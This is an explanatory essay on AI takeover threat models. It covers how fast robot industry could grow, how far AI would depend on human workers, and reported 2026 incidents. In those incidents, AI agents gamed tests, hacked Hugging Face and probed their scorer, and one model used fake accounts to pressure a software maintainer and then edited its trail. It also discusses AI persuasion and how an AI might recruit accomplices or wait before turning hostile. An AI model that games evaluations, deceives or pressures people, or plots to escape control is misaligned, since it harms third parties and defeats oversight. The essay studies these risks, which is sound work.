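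The other method estimates how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the factory already exists. A company normally spreads a factory's cost over about ten years of production, and an industry that doubled every few months would have to pay for new factories almost at once. This raises the estimate to one or two years, and savings on human designers and managers bring it back down to about one. Forethought puts less weight on this method.

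The one-year figure is uncertain. Forethought's main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix with the calculations ends with a suggested figure of "a few years". The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed gains from AI management. Without them, the factory method gives a doubling time closer to two years than one.

#### How the doublings could speed up

Products usually get cheaper to make as an industry grows. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before robots become half as expensive to make, at which point they would multiply twice as fast. Suppose the cost halves every three doublings, and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three would take a year and a half in total, and the three after that would take nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years, instead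 of the nine years it would take at a constant rate.

Large machines would eventually reach a limit, and Forethought expects much smaller ones to replace them, because small things are faster to build. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought treats days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time. These animals show that something with a brain can copy itself that quickly from ordinary materials, but not that it could also build a power station. For now, the later part of the model is speculation about what physics allows, while the one-year figure is at least based on real factories.

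#### Why the industrial explosion would come later

Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to be slower at first. AI research happens entirely on computers, while robots work in the physical world, where collecting data is expensive. The underlying technologies also improve at different rates. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI methods doubles every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double. And a company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to make millions of humanoid robots after perfecting the design.

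Davidson and MacAskill argue in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is nevertheless stronger in physical industry than in software. A second factory doubles output even without new ideas, whereas AI research on a fixed stock of chips depends on ideas that get harder to find. The intelligence explosion may therefore be more likely than industrial growth to fizzle out, even if it starts sooner.

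### Mines, permits and money

Forethought's calculation covers manufacturing, but factories depend on mines, power stations and building firms too. Binder includes these by using government tables that record what each American industry buys from every other. If there were only one industry, its fastest possible growth rate would be

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *k*.

For each dollar of yearly output, *a* is the cost of the materials used up, *d* is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and *k* is the value of the equipment needed. With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the growth rate *g* is 0.5 a year and output doubles in 0.69/*g* years, or about 1.4 years. Binder solves the same problem for about 400 industries at once, assuming that robots do all the work and technology otherwise stays the same. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) adds complications one at a time, and the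 table gives the resulting doubling times in years.

| What the calculation includes | Factories on current schedules | Factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free robot labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Also the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Also more expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Also delays in building and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Also consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 |

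These results are close to Forethought's, but the two estimates are not fully independent. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting the factory method, and both start from American data on buildings and equipment. Binder's version is more convincing because it counts the whole supply chain and allows for wear.

The table describes an economy already reorganised for growth. Machinery is about 1% of American output today and would be 17% in the fastest-growing economy. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AI became able to do all the work, and another two years to double again. Robot output would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Assuming that today's industry doubles every year once human-level AI arrives would therefore overestimate the early growth.

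A critic of Forethought's estimate objected that mining couldn't expand fast enough. Finding a deposit and establishing that it is worth mining normally takes more than ten years, planning the mine and getting permits takes nearly two, and building it takes over two and a half. Forethought replied that the industry could double in less than three years even if each mine took three years to build. If it doubled every year, it could start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This works if planners order the mines well before they need them and already know where to dig. It doesn't help in the first three years, when only existing mines are producing.

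Binder finds that metals would do little to limit growth, because mining of all kinds is only about 1% of output. If copper mines needed two or three times as much equipment for each tonne, growth would slow only slightly. Oil is a bigger problem, since an economy that grew fourfold would use up most of the remaining reserves. With solar or nuclear power instead, Binder's estimates of the doubling time rise to around a year and a half.

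The critic also argued that AI would push up interest rates and make mines hard to finance. The authors answered that AI companies would have enormous revenues and that robots would build much of the equipment themselves. That is plausible for a large robot industry, but a new one would have to buy nearly everything from other firms. Computer chips could also slow growth. Binder calculates that robots and chips would account for such a small share of output that a tenfold rise in their cost would not stop rapid growth. But even a cheap part can hold up everything else if only a few factories in the world can make it.

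Permits are a different kind of obstacle, because people can choose to keep them. Forethought's estimate assumes that human rules don't slow anything down. Binder expects rules to delay the explosion but not stop it, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. Data on steel and electricity purchases can't support this political judgment. A reader who reposted the interview with Binder in Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

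### Comparing the two speeds

How many robots exist when AI becomes wildly superhuman depends on both explosions. Suppose AI takes *T* years to get there from human level, robot-run industry starts growing *L* years after human-level AI arrives, and its doubling time is *D* years. If *T* is greater than *L*, the industry grows by a factor of

2^((*T* − *L*)/*D*).

| Years from human-level to wildly superhuman AI | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year after a two-year delay |
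|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 5.7 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 256 |

If an intelligence explosion takes one year, the stock of robots at most doubles in that time. Counterpoint Research's figures suggest the world will have perhaps 70,000 recent humanoids at the end of 2026, which one doubling would raise to about 140,000. Humanoids could multiply faster than this for a while, as they are doing now, because car factories and their suppliers can switch to making them. But Denain and Rivière expect companies to spend much of the first year after a surge in demand building new factories. So if a one-year explosion began soon, there would still be few robots at the end of it on any of these estimates.

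The outcome of a ten-year transition is much less certain. The factor ranges from 32 to 1,024 in the table, and falling costs could raise it further. The number of robots would certainly be large, but its effect on the risk of takeover would depend on who controlled them. If one company's AI ran most of the world's robots, a single software update could turn them all against people. If rival governments ran them on separate systems and kept a way to switch them off by hand, a hostile AI would have to defeat or take control of each fleet, and some of the robots could defend people.

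After a fast intelligence explosion, a hostile AI would have less machinery to use, and people would be less prepared. If the AI needed tens of millions of robots to win, people would still have some time to respond. Going from 140,000 robots to about 70 million takes nine doublings, or nine years at one doubling a year. With the falling costs in the earlier example, it takes a little over five years, and a vastly superhuman AI might shorten that by inventing better machines. The extra time would help only if people realised that the AI was hostile, since otherwise they might spend it building the robots for the AI.

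Growth models can't show how many robots a takeover would require, and it might not require any. They are more useful for predicting what happens once somebody has the lead. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, including weapons. This assumes that both economies start at the same size. An AI or a country that began with a tenth of its rivals' industry would need a head start of more than three years just to draw level, and its rivals would probably notice before then.

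Production records are good evidence against a secret robot army, because nobody could hide twenty enormous factories or an order for most of the world's reducers. But the records don't count against the possibility that companies and governments build a robot army openly because they trust the AI that runs it. If AI became far more capable than humans within a year or so, people would still be doing nearly all the world's physical work, so a hostile AI would have to get people to do the physical work it needed.

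## How many human workers AI systems would still need

The number of people an AI would need depends partly on how long it has to last. To keep a data centre running for another week, it needs people to operate power stations and mend cables. To last for decades, it also needs people who can make new chips and everyone who supplies the chip makers.

### The work behind a data centre

A chip begins as quartz. Miners dig it up, refineries turn it into pure silicon, and wafer makers slice the silicon into thin discs. Chip factories then print circuits onto the discs with lithography machines, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML has thousands of suppliers. Other people build the data centres, fuel the power stations and repair the grid. If robots did all this work, they would also have to build and repair robots.

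Self-sufficient AI could run and expand this whole chain after every person had died. At first the AI systems might multiply without new hardware by making their code more efficient, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. In Planned Obsolescence, she adds that the AI would have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short, and protect itself from disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Knowing how to do all this wouldn't be enough. If people were still running the power stations when they died, an AI that understood power stations perfectly might lose its electricity before it had built robots to run them. Cotra doubts people will keep such jobs for long, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own work as fast as they can.

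Dependence on people is also a matter of degree. In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures it by how much an industry's output would fall if everyone in it stopped work. In every major industry so far, output would fall by 100%. Without farm workers, for example, combine harvesters would stand idle. Cotra says machines reach "adequacy" when they can produce anything at all by themselves, and "parity" when losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people. They reach "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left.

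In the industries that make and run AI, adequacy is roughly the point where AI becomes barely self-sufficient. An AI at that point might survive if everyone died, but it would keep only a small fraction of its industry, so it would still have a strong reason to keep people working. That reason would be gone by the time it reached supremacy. Cotra expects every country to rely on a fully automated military by then, and thinks AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to.

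### Why extinction would need self-sufficient AI

The research group AI Impacts expanded on Cotra's argument that AI systems would destroy themselves if they killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient. It put the working life of the chips that run AI at about five to seven years, and noted that much of the knowledge needed to replace them is in engineers' heads. An AI that had never run a chip factory would be relying on untested skills to survive. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI learning to run its own factories and power grid much more easily than one lying about its aims. The practice would be harder to notice if companies had asked the AI to run their factories, since it would look like ordinary business.

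The LessWrong post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* agrees with Cotra that an AI could rule people without having robots to replace them. It describes a scenario in which an AI gains power in one country and builds its robots there, with chip factories as the main difficulty. It gives a rough guess of about a year for this, far faster than the robot production estimates already described would allow. It also acknowledges that such an industry would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, and that other countries might discover it and attack.

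Some critics of the post think the AI wouldn't have to hide, because companies would gladly buy its robots and help with any work the robots couldn't do. Others doubt that an AI would need a complete industry before it killed everyone. They argue that hundreds of millions of usable chips and many solar panels would remain. A few robots could salvage these, build cruder robots out of car parts, and eventually make chips by a slow method much simpler than today's. Sceptics of this scenario answer that the power grid would fail within days and that each generation of scrap-built robots would be worse than the last, though one concedes that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild slowly.

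If the critics are right, an AI would need only enough robots to survive until it could build the rest. That would take fewer robots than running every mine and factory from the first day, but attempting it with the robots of 2026 would still be reckless.

Korhonen (2026), in *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, turned this gamble into a small mathematical model. *M* is the amount of industry that machines can run by themselves, *C* is the amount of working computing hardware, and *S* is the industrial support the AI gets from people and machines together. Each has a maximum of 1. Machine industry grows at the rate

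*r*·*C*·*S*·(1 − *M*) − *δ*·*M*,

where *r* is how fast the AI can build and *δ* is how fast its machines wear out. Computing hardware also needs support, so *C* gradually moves towards *S*. Suppose the AI attacks human industry early and *S* falls by half. *C* eventually falls by half too, which cuts new building to a quarter, while the machines wear out as fast as before. Machine industry may then shrink, which reduces support further, until people and AI collapse together. If the AI waits until its machines can support one another, *S* stays high without people. With other settings human industry recovers and the AI remains dependent on it. Korhonen chose the numbers for illustration, so the model can't show which outcome is likely, but it does show why an AI that planned ahead would have a reason to wait.

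### Cotra and Lee's forecasts

In their discussion for the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee gave very different forecasts for self-sufficient AI. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to exist within ten years, and she had written in January 2026 that it might exist within five. Lee sees less than a 10% chance of it within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

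Lee and Cotra disagree partly about robot hands. Lee thinks today's humanoids are much worse than people at handling objects because picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force, while Cotra attributes more of the problem to their software. But Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

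Lee worries more about durability. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless to most businesses. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if capable robots existed and their production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth becomes quite predictable once it starts, but said that progress on repair doesn't become predictable in the same way.

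Repair matters even more to an AI without people, because its robots would have to fix each other. Suppose each robot breaks down after 168 hours of work, or one week of running day and night. If another robot can fix it in eight hours, repairs take up about 5% of the robots' time. If each repair takes 100 hours, they take up more than a third, and if it takes longer than 168 hours, the robots spend most of their time on repairs. These figures are invented, but they show that counting robots can greatly overstate how much mining or building they could do.

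Lee is cautious partly because one of his own predictions was wrong. Six years earlier, he had watched Starship's wheeled robots deliver food and written that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits all played a part. Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. The software now works, but Waymo still needs years to put enough cars on the road. From these cases, Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and repair.

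Delivering lunches was never very profitable, so Starship is weak evidence about an industry that could sell every robot it made. Waymo is a better comparison because people want driverless taxis and the company has plenty of money. But Waymo has to satisfy regulators and protect passengers, and an AI running a mine after everyone had died would not have to do either.

#### Skills nobody has written down

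Lee also asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. *The Silicon Leash*, a blog post arguing that AI will depend on people for at least ten to twenty years, gives Samsung as a real example. Samsung has the same lithography machines as the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, but for years it has got far fewer working chips from each wafer.

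Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this kind of work because automating it is profitable, and that AI may also become good enough at learning to do an unfamiliar job badly at first and then improve by trial and error. Lee doubted that automating it would be profitable, since chip factories have probably automated most of their routine tasks already and still need people to fix the machines. Cotra answered that the money would come from opening new factories, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Samsung's difficulties support Lee's view that machines and manuals aren't enough. But Samsung's engineers can't watch TSMC's engineers at work, whereas an AI that TSMC had used for years could learn from every fault and repair.

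Cotra also considers a route that avoids humanoid robots. A superintelligence might direct people in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks technology that different from today's could take decades to develop. Here they disagree about how fast a superintelligence could invent things, which can't be settled with data on robots.

Lee and Cotra's forecasts are careful opinions and can't establish a date. Lee, who has reported on robotics, says he doesn't know enough about semiconductors to hold a strong view, and Cotra, who works on forecasting AI, wants to learn more about the physical limits of robot hands. They agree on what would change their minds, including the number, abilities and cost of humanoid robots. Lee pays special attention to humanoids because he expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job, with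 a person doing the rest. If robotics improved quickly but few humanoids appeared, he would conclude that people were still essential. Shipments of humanoids are growing fast, but so few of the robots do ordinary work that the figures don't yet clearly favour either forecast.

### From tens of millions of workers to thousands

Cotra guesses that AI systems currently need tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. But Cotra imagines a future in which millions of robots do most of the physical work and AI systems direct thousands of people through cameras and earpieces to fill the gaps. AI systems might reach that point well before they could manage without people.

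Lee doesn't think thousands of human workers would be enough, because the places where robots would need help are all over the world. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the robots get stuck. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Even if each job needed a person only 1% of the time, the AI couldn't put all the workers in one place.

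Older guesses about how many people it takes to maintain modern technology are higher. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes the novelist Charles Stross, who put the number between 100 million and one billion. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* gets about 600 million by adding up the population of the United States, the foreigners who supply it, and the people who supply those foreigners. These totals include children and pensioners, and cover everything a rich society consumes. Since slightly under half the world's people have jobs, Stross's lower figure implies 40 or 50 million workers, which is close to Cotra's guess. None of these figures comes from counting the jobs involved.

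The fewer human workers an AI needs, the smaller the share of people who would have to be willing to help it. Twenty million workers would be about one person in every 400, while a thousand would be one in eight million, and almost any cause can find that many supporters. At $50,000 a year each, a thousand workers would cost $50 million a year and 20 million would cost $1 trillion. This is why Cotra thinks a few coerced people or willing defectors become very important in takeover scenarios once the number falls to thousands or hundreds.

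The workers' skills matter as well as their number. An AI that needed a thousand people only to carry boxes and turn screws as instructed could replace anyone who refused. But if those thousand were the only people who understood a chip factory, each of them could do real damage by leaving.

Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain, recording how many people, machines and power stations a population of millions of AIs needs, and to track the numbers over time. This would replace guesses of "tens of millions" with a count. It could also show which jobs need years of training, which sites have no substitute, and how soon AI would fail if particular workers stopped. But the map would describe an industry that people designed to keep costs low, and an AI concerned only with survival might accept slower and simpler methods that needed far fewer workers. The map also could not show how many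 of the workers would obey.

### Whether dependence protects people

*The Silicon Leash* makes the hopeful argument that an AI that took control by force would lose engineers' unwritten knowledge, because nobody can extract it from people who won't cooperate. The paper concludes that the AI would have to reach an agreement with humanity.

Force can get skilled work out of people. In the Soviet Union under Stalin, the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev both worked in prison design bureaus. Prisoners can work slowly or hide what they know, so an AI might get worse chips from frightened engineers than from free ones. It would still get some chips, and it could offer engineers good pay as an alternative to prison.

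Workers have more power if they refuse together. AI Impacts points out that an AI would have to win over everyone in the world with the skills it needed, which is much harder than persuading a few people it had picked. In 1974 a strike by British coal miners led the government to call an election, which it lost. When the miners went on strike again in 1984, coal still produced most of the country's electricity, but the government had built up large stocks and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strike failed after a year. An essential workforce can therefore lose if its opponent has prepared and some of its members won't join the strike.

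An AI might have large stocks too. Suppose chips last six years and the number in use has been doubling every year. Only one chip in eight would be more than three years old, so if every chip factory closed, seven-eighths would still be working three years later. Power-station workers could stop an AI much sooner, but they would also cut off homes, hospitals and water pumps. The more people rely on AI, the more stopping it would harm them, and Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

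To resist, workers would also have to know that something was wrong. A critic of the LessWrong post observed that police officers already arrest people because a computer shows a warrant. If an AI gained control of a government or a large company without an open fight, tens of millions of workers might carry on with their jobs. The AI wouldn't have to recruit them, because their employers already pay them.

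Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a formal model of when dependence on people makes AI behave well. In the model, AI systems compete to make more copies of themselves, and helping people uses resources they could have spent on copying. But copies of the same system can all fail at once, and people then decide which systems to restore. If people prefer the systems that have helped them, being helpful improves a system's chance of being restored, so helpful systems can spread.

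This works only if people are good enough at telling which systems have helped. Below a certain accuracy, competition favours AIs that don't help at all, even when they can't restore themselves. It also fails once AIs can do enough of their own restoration, however good people's judgment is. Checking AI systems takes effort and everyone shares the benefits, so people are tempted to leave the checking to others. Lo and Zhao find that, under their assumptions, AIs that can't restore themselves never drive the human population to zero, because they decline along with the people who restore them. But the model leaves out deliberate planning, and an AI that planned ahead could be helpful only for as long as it needed people.

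AI systems' need for human workers would probably shrink gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes machine industry becoming independent in stages, so that an AI could keep reducing its exposure to human intervention without fighting a decisive war. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect a superintelligence to use human infrastructure while it builds its own. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two AI systems rule over people first and build a self-contained robot economy later. The people don't notice because they no longer have the power to investigate questions of security. The scenario shows how people could lose control while AI systems still needed them, and then have no way to regain it, but it isn't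 evidence that events would go this way.

Greenblatt gives AI's dependence on people only a small role in his estimates. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of all people would die on average across the possible outcomes, with around a 25% chance of extinction. He mentions that an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a transitional period. But he relies much more on the possibility that the AI would care slightly about people, or that someone else would give it a reason to keep them alive, since keeping them alive would take very little of its resources.

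Workers have the most leverage before companies automate their jobs, and they could use it to demand that people keep control of power stations and chip factories. For this to work, their employers would have to turn down cheaper labour, and so would rival countries. An AI whose goals favoured automating those jobs could use its influence over people to argue for automation.

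## What AI systems have achieved through computers and people

The argument about AI acting through others has so far relied on theory and history, but how much influence AI could have over people it can't force is also partly a question of fact. AI systems without bodies have already broken into real companies' computers and put pressure on a stranger, and one designed proteins that worked in a laboratory. None of these systems was wildly superhuman or tried to take over a country.

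### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that the agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, over several days.

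The incident began when one agent concluded that it couldn't solve its exercise honestly and set up an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the findings that more than 50 agents posted there within a few hours. About 1,200 used it between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this cheating. Within hours of one agent finding a way in, hundreds were using it to take data and look for deeper access.

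Based on OpenAI's first account, The Decoder reported that the agents broke in to steal answers to the exercises. The investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that a different motive was more common. Many agents already had a way to cheat, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about it for the others. The agents don't seem to have wanted money or power.

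The coordination matters more for takeover than the stolen data. Cold Takes' argument that AI could win by numbers depends on a large population of AIs being able to organise itself. In this case, hundreds of agents divided up work and made sacrifices for one another without a human organiser. However, one internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for only about 5%. Cooperation among near-copies of one model is weak evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would join forces, which Greenblatt and Patel disagree about.

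The agents were also poor at hiding. They tried to alter the records of what they had done, but the investigators saw no case of an agent changing the original transcripts, and the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. However, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack, and that the compromise of its own computers continued after 13 July. The investigation didn't cover those events or examine how badly the agents had compromised security, so the number of agents involved is better established than the damage they did.

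#### The maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident later that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records.

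In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The code needed approval from a maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. The agent created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected it, and AISI (2026) said in October that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

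The agent tried to get a person to do something it couldn't do alone, but the person was used to checking strangers' code and refused. One refusal is weak evidence of how often such attempts would work. AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

An AI can also approach many people with little effort. If each maintainer had, say, a 2% chance of giving in, an agent that approached 100 of them would have about an 87% chance of persuading at least one. But about 98 would refuse, and they could warn others about the attempt.

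AISI's own staff noticed the attack because their general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. They ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the attack had already been going on for days. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the agents as they worked.

#### Whether the model knew its target was real

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack by replaying the incident in simulation. They gave the model up to 16 extra pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued attacking in every sample. When they also added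 a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

They then gave eight models 100 simulated scenarios with similar temptations. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them never did. When Mythos 5 did not try, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, such as difficulty opening an account. A more capable model with the same inclinations would probably face fewer obstacles.

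Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often, but they also recognised more often that someone was testing their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better aims rather than better recognition of the test. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour was even harder to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

Such incidents seem to be rare so far. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four others, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a mistake in the setup. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But its first scan flagged only 9.2 million of them for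 possible internet access, so in most of the others the models probably could not have attacked anyone outside.

### A simulated company with no one on guard

AISI also measures how well AI can hack when told to. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The range has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

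In November, GPT-6.2 Astra compromised Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost about $168,000, so money would hardly limit an AI that tried to attack many networks of this kind.

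Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. All 23 successes were against the same network, so they are strong evidence that the models can beat that network but much weaker evidence that they can beat others.

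Breaking in is also a different skill from staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% for evading detection, against 51% for the older model. It also failed against fully hardened targets. These are only two models, and evasion could improve. But most takeover arguments depend on the AI working unnoticed until it is too late to stop it, so if evasion doesn't improve, progress towards takeover will be slower than the rapid progress at breaking in suggests.

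What an attacker gains depends on what the network controls. Someone who takes over a company's office computers can read its secrets, stop its payroll or send orders in a manager's name. The company can disconnect the computers and rebuild them from backups, which may be expensive but doesn't require defeating anyone. Zero Energy contains no power station or weapon, so AISI's result doesn't show that the same models could take control of one, much less keep it once engineers began disconnecting equipment.

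### How far AI can change people's minds

The failed attempt to influence the maintainer involved one person, but researchers have measured AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025 that are much less capable than the best current ones.

The largest of these studies is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025) by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part, and 19 AI models tried to change their opinions on 707 political issues. The most persuasive version moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. After a month, roughly two-fifths of the effect of an ordinary conversation remained. Training a model to persuade helped more than making it bigger or letting it tailor arguments to the individual,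 but it also tended to make the model's claims less accurate.

Opinions about well-known politicians moved less in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for a candidate before the 2024 presidential election. Talking with a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland found shifts of around 10 points. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they had already heard a great deal about both candidates.

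In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had participants take a quiz while a partner tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants chose the promoted answer about 68% of the time with Claude and about 60% of the time with a human partner. The human partners were ordinary people, and the study didn't include experts such as trial lawyers or professional fraudsters.

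All these participants had agreed to talk, and none of them risked anything by changing their minds about something like a tax policy. A power-station engineer who helps an AI against his employer may go to prison, so we can't assume that the average shift of 4 or 16 points would apply to him.

Modest average effects also don't show that an AI couldn't recruit a small group of devoted accomplices. Changing an election result would require shifting many people's opinions slightly, and the experiments suggest that an AI might be able to do that. But an AI that needed only a thousand accomplices could ignore everyone who was hard to persuade, and a trial with 77,000 participants would probably include none of the people it was looking for. The users who demanded GPT-4o back are a better indication that some people are unusually open to influence.

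Elections and recruitment also take longer than one conversation. Over several months, an AI could learn what a person cared about and gain their trust, which might make it far more persuasive than these experiments found. But it would also have to compete with the person's friends, newspapers and other AI systems, which laboratory studies leave out.

### Proteins designed by reasoning and tested by hand

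Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, whereas designers normally use specialised biology programs.

GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised programs then supplied amino-acid sequences to produce those shapes and chose which candidates to test. OpenAI and the protein company Onava had 322 candidates tested in a laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports. Each target had at least one success. The original paper on RFdiffusion, an older specialised program, reported a success rate of 19%.

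The models did much better when they started from something that already worked. In a second round, they rewrote the target-binding parts of six nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, and 128 of 182 new versions bound (70%). They also redesigned five antibodies used as medicines, and 179 of 272 fragments could still bind (66%). These success rates are impressive, but nature or earlier researchers had already solved most of the problem.

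People who think intelligence is what matters can fairly point out that a system with no laboratory or hands produced working designs. But 287 designs from the first round didn't bind, a result that those who stress physical limits can cite. Neither GPT-6.2 nor the specialised programs that screened the candidates could tell in advance which ones would fail, so somebody had to make the proteins and measure them.

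The hit rate determines how much of an obstacle this is. If each design independently has an 11% chance of binding, testing 20 gives about a 90% chance of at least one success. Any small laboratory could run that many tests, whereas a designer who guessed at random would need far more. But a useful medicine needs other properties besides binding. Suppose it needs three in total, each with an 11% chance, and researchers can find out only at the end whether a design has all three. They would then need to test around 1,800 designs for the same 90% chance. If they could test for one property at a time and keep what worked, about 60 tests might be enough, but they would have to run them in three successive rounds.

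A better designer would raise the hit rate, and there is no obvious reason for the rate to stop at 11%. According to OpenAI, 43.7% of a newer internal model's designs met the requirements of a computer benchmark, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. That comparison used computed scores, and laboratory tests have not yet shown whether the improvement is real. Even with a hit rate of 90%, a designer would still need some tests, but so few that they might attract no attention.

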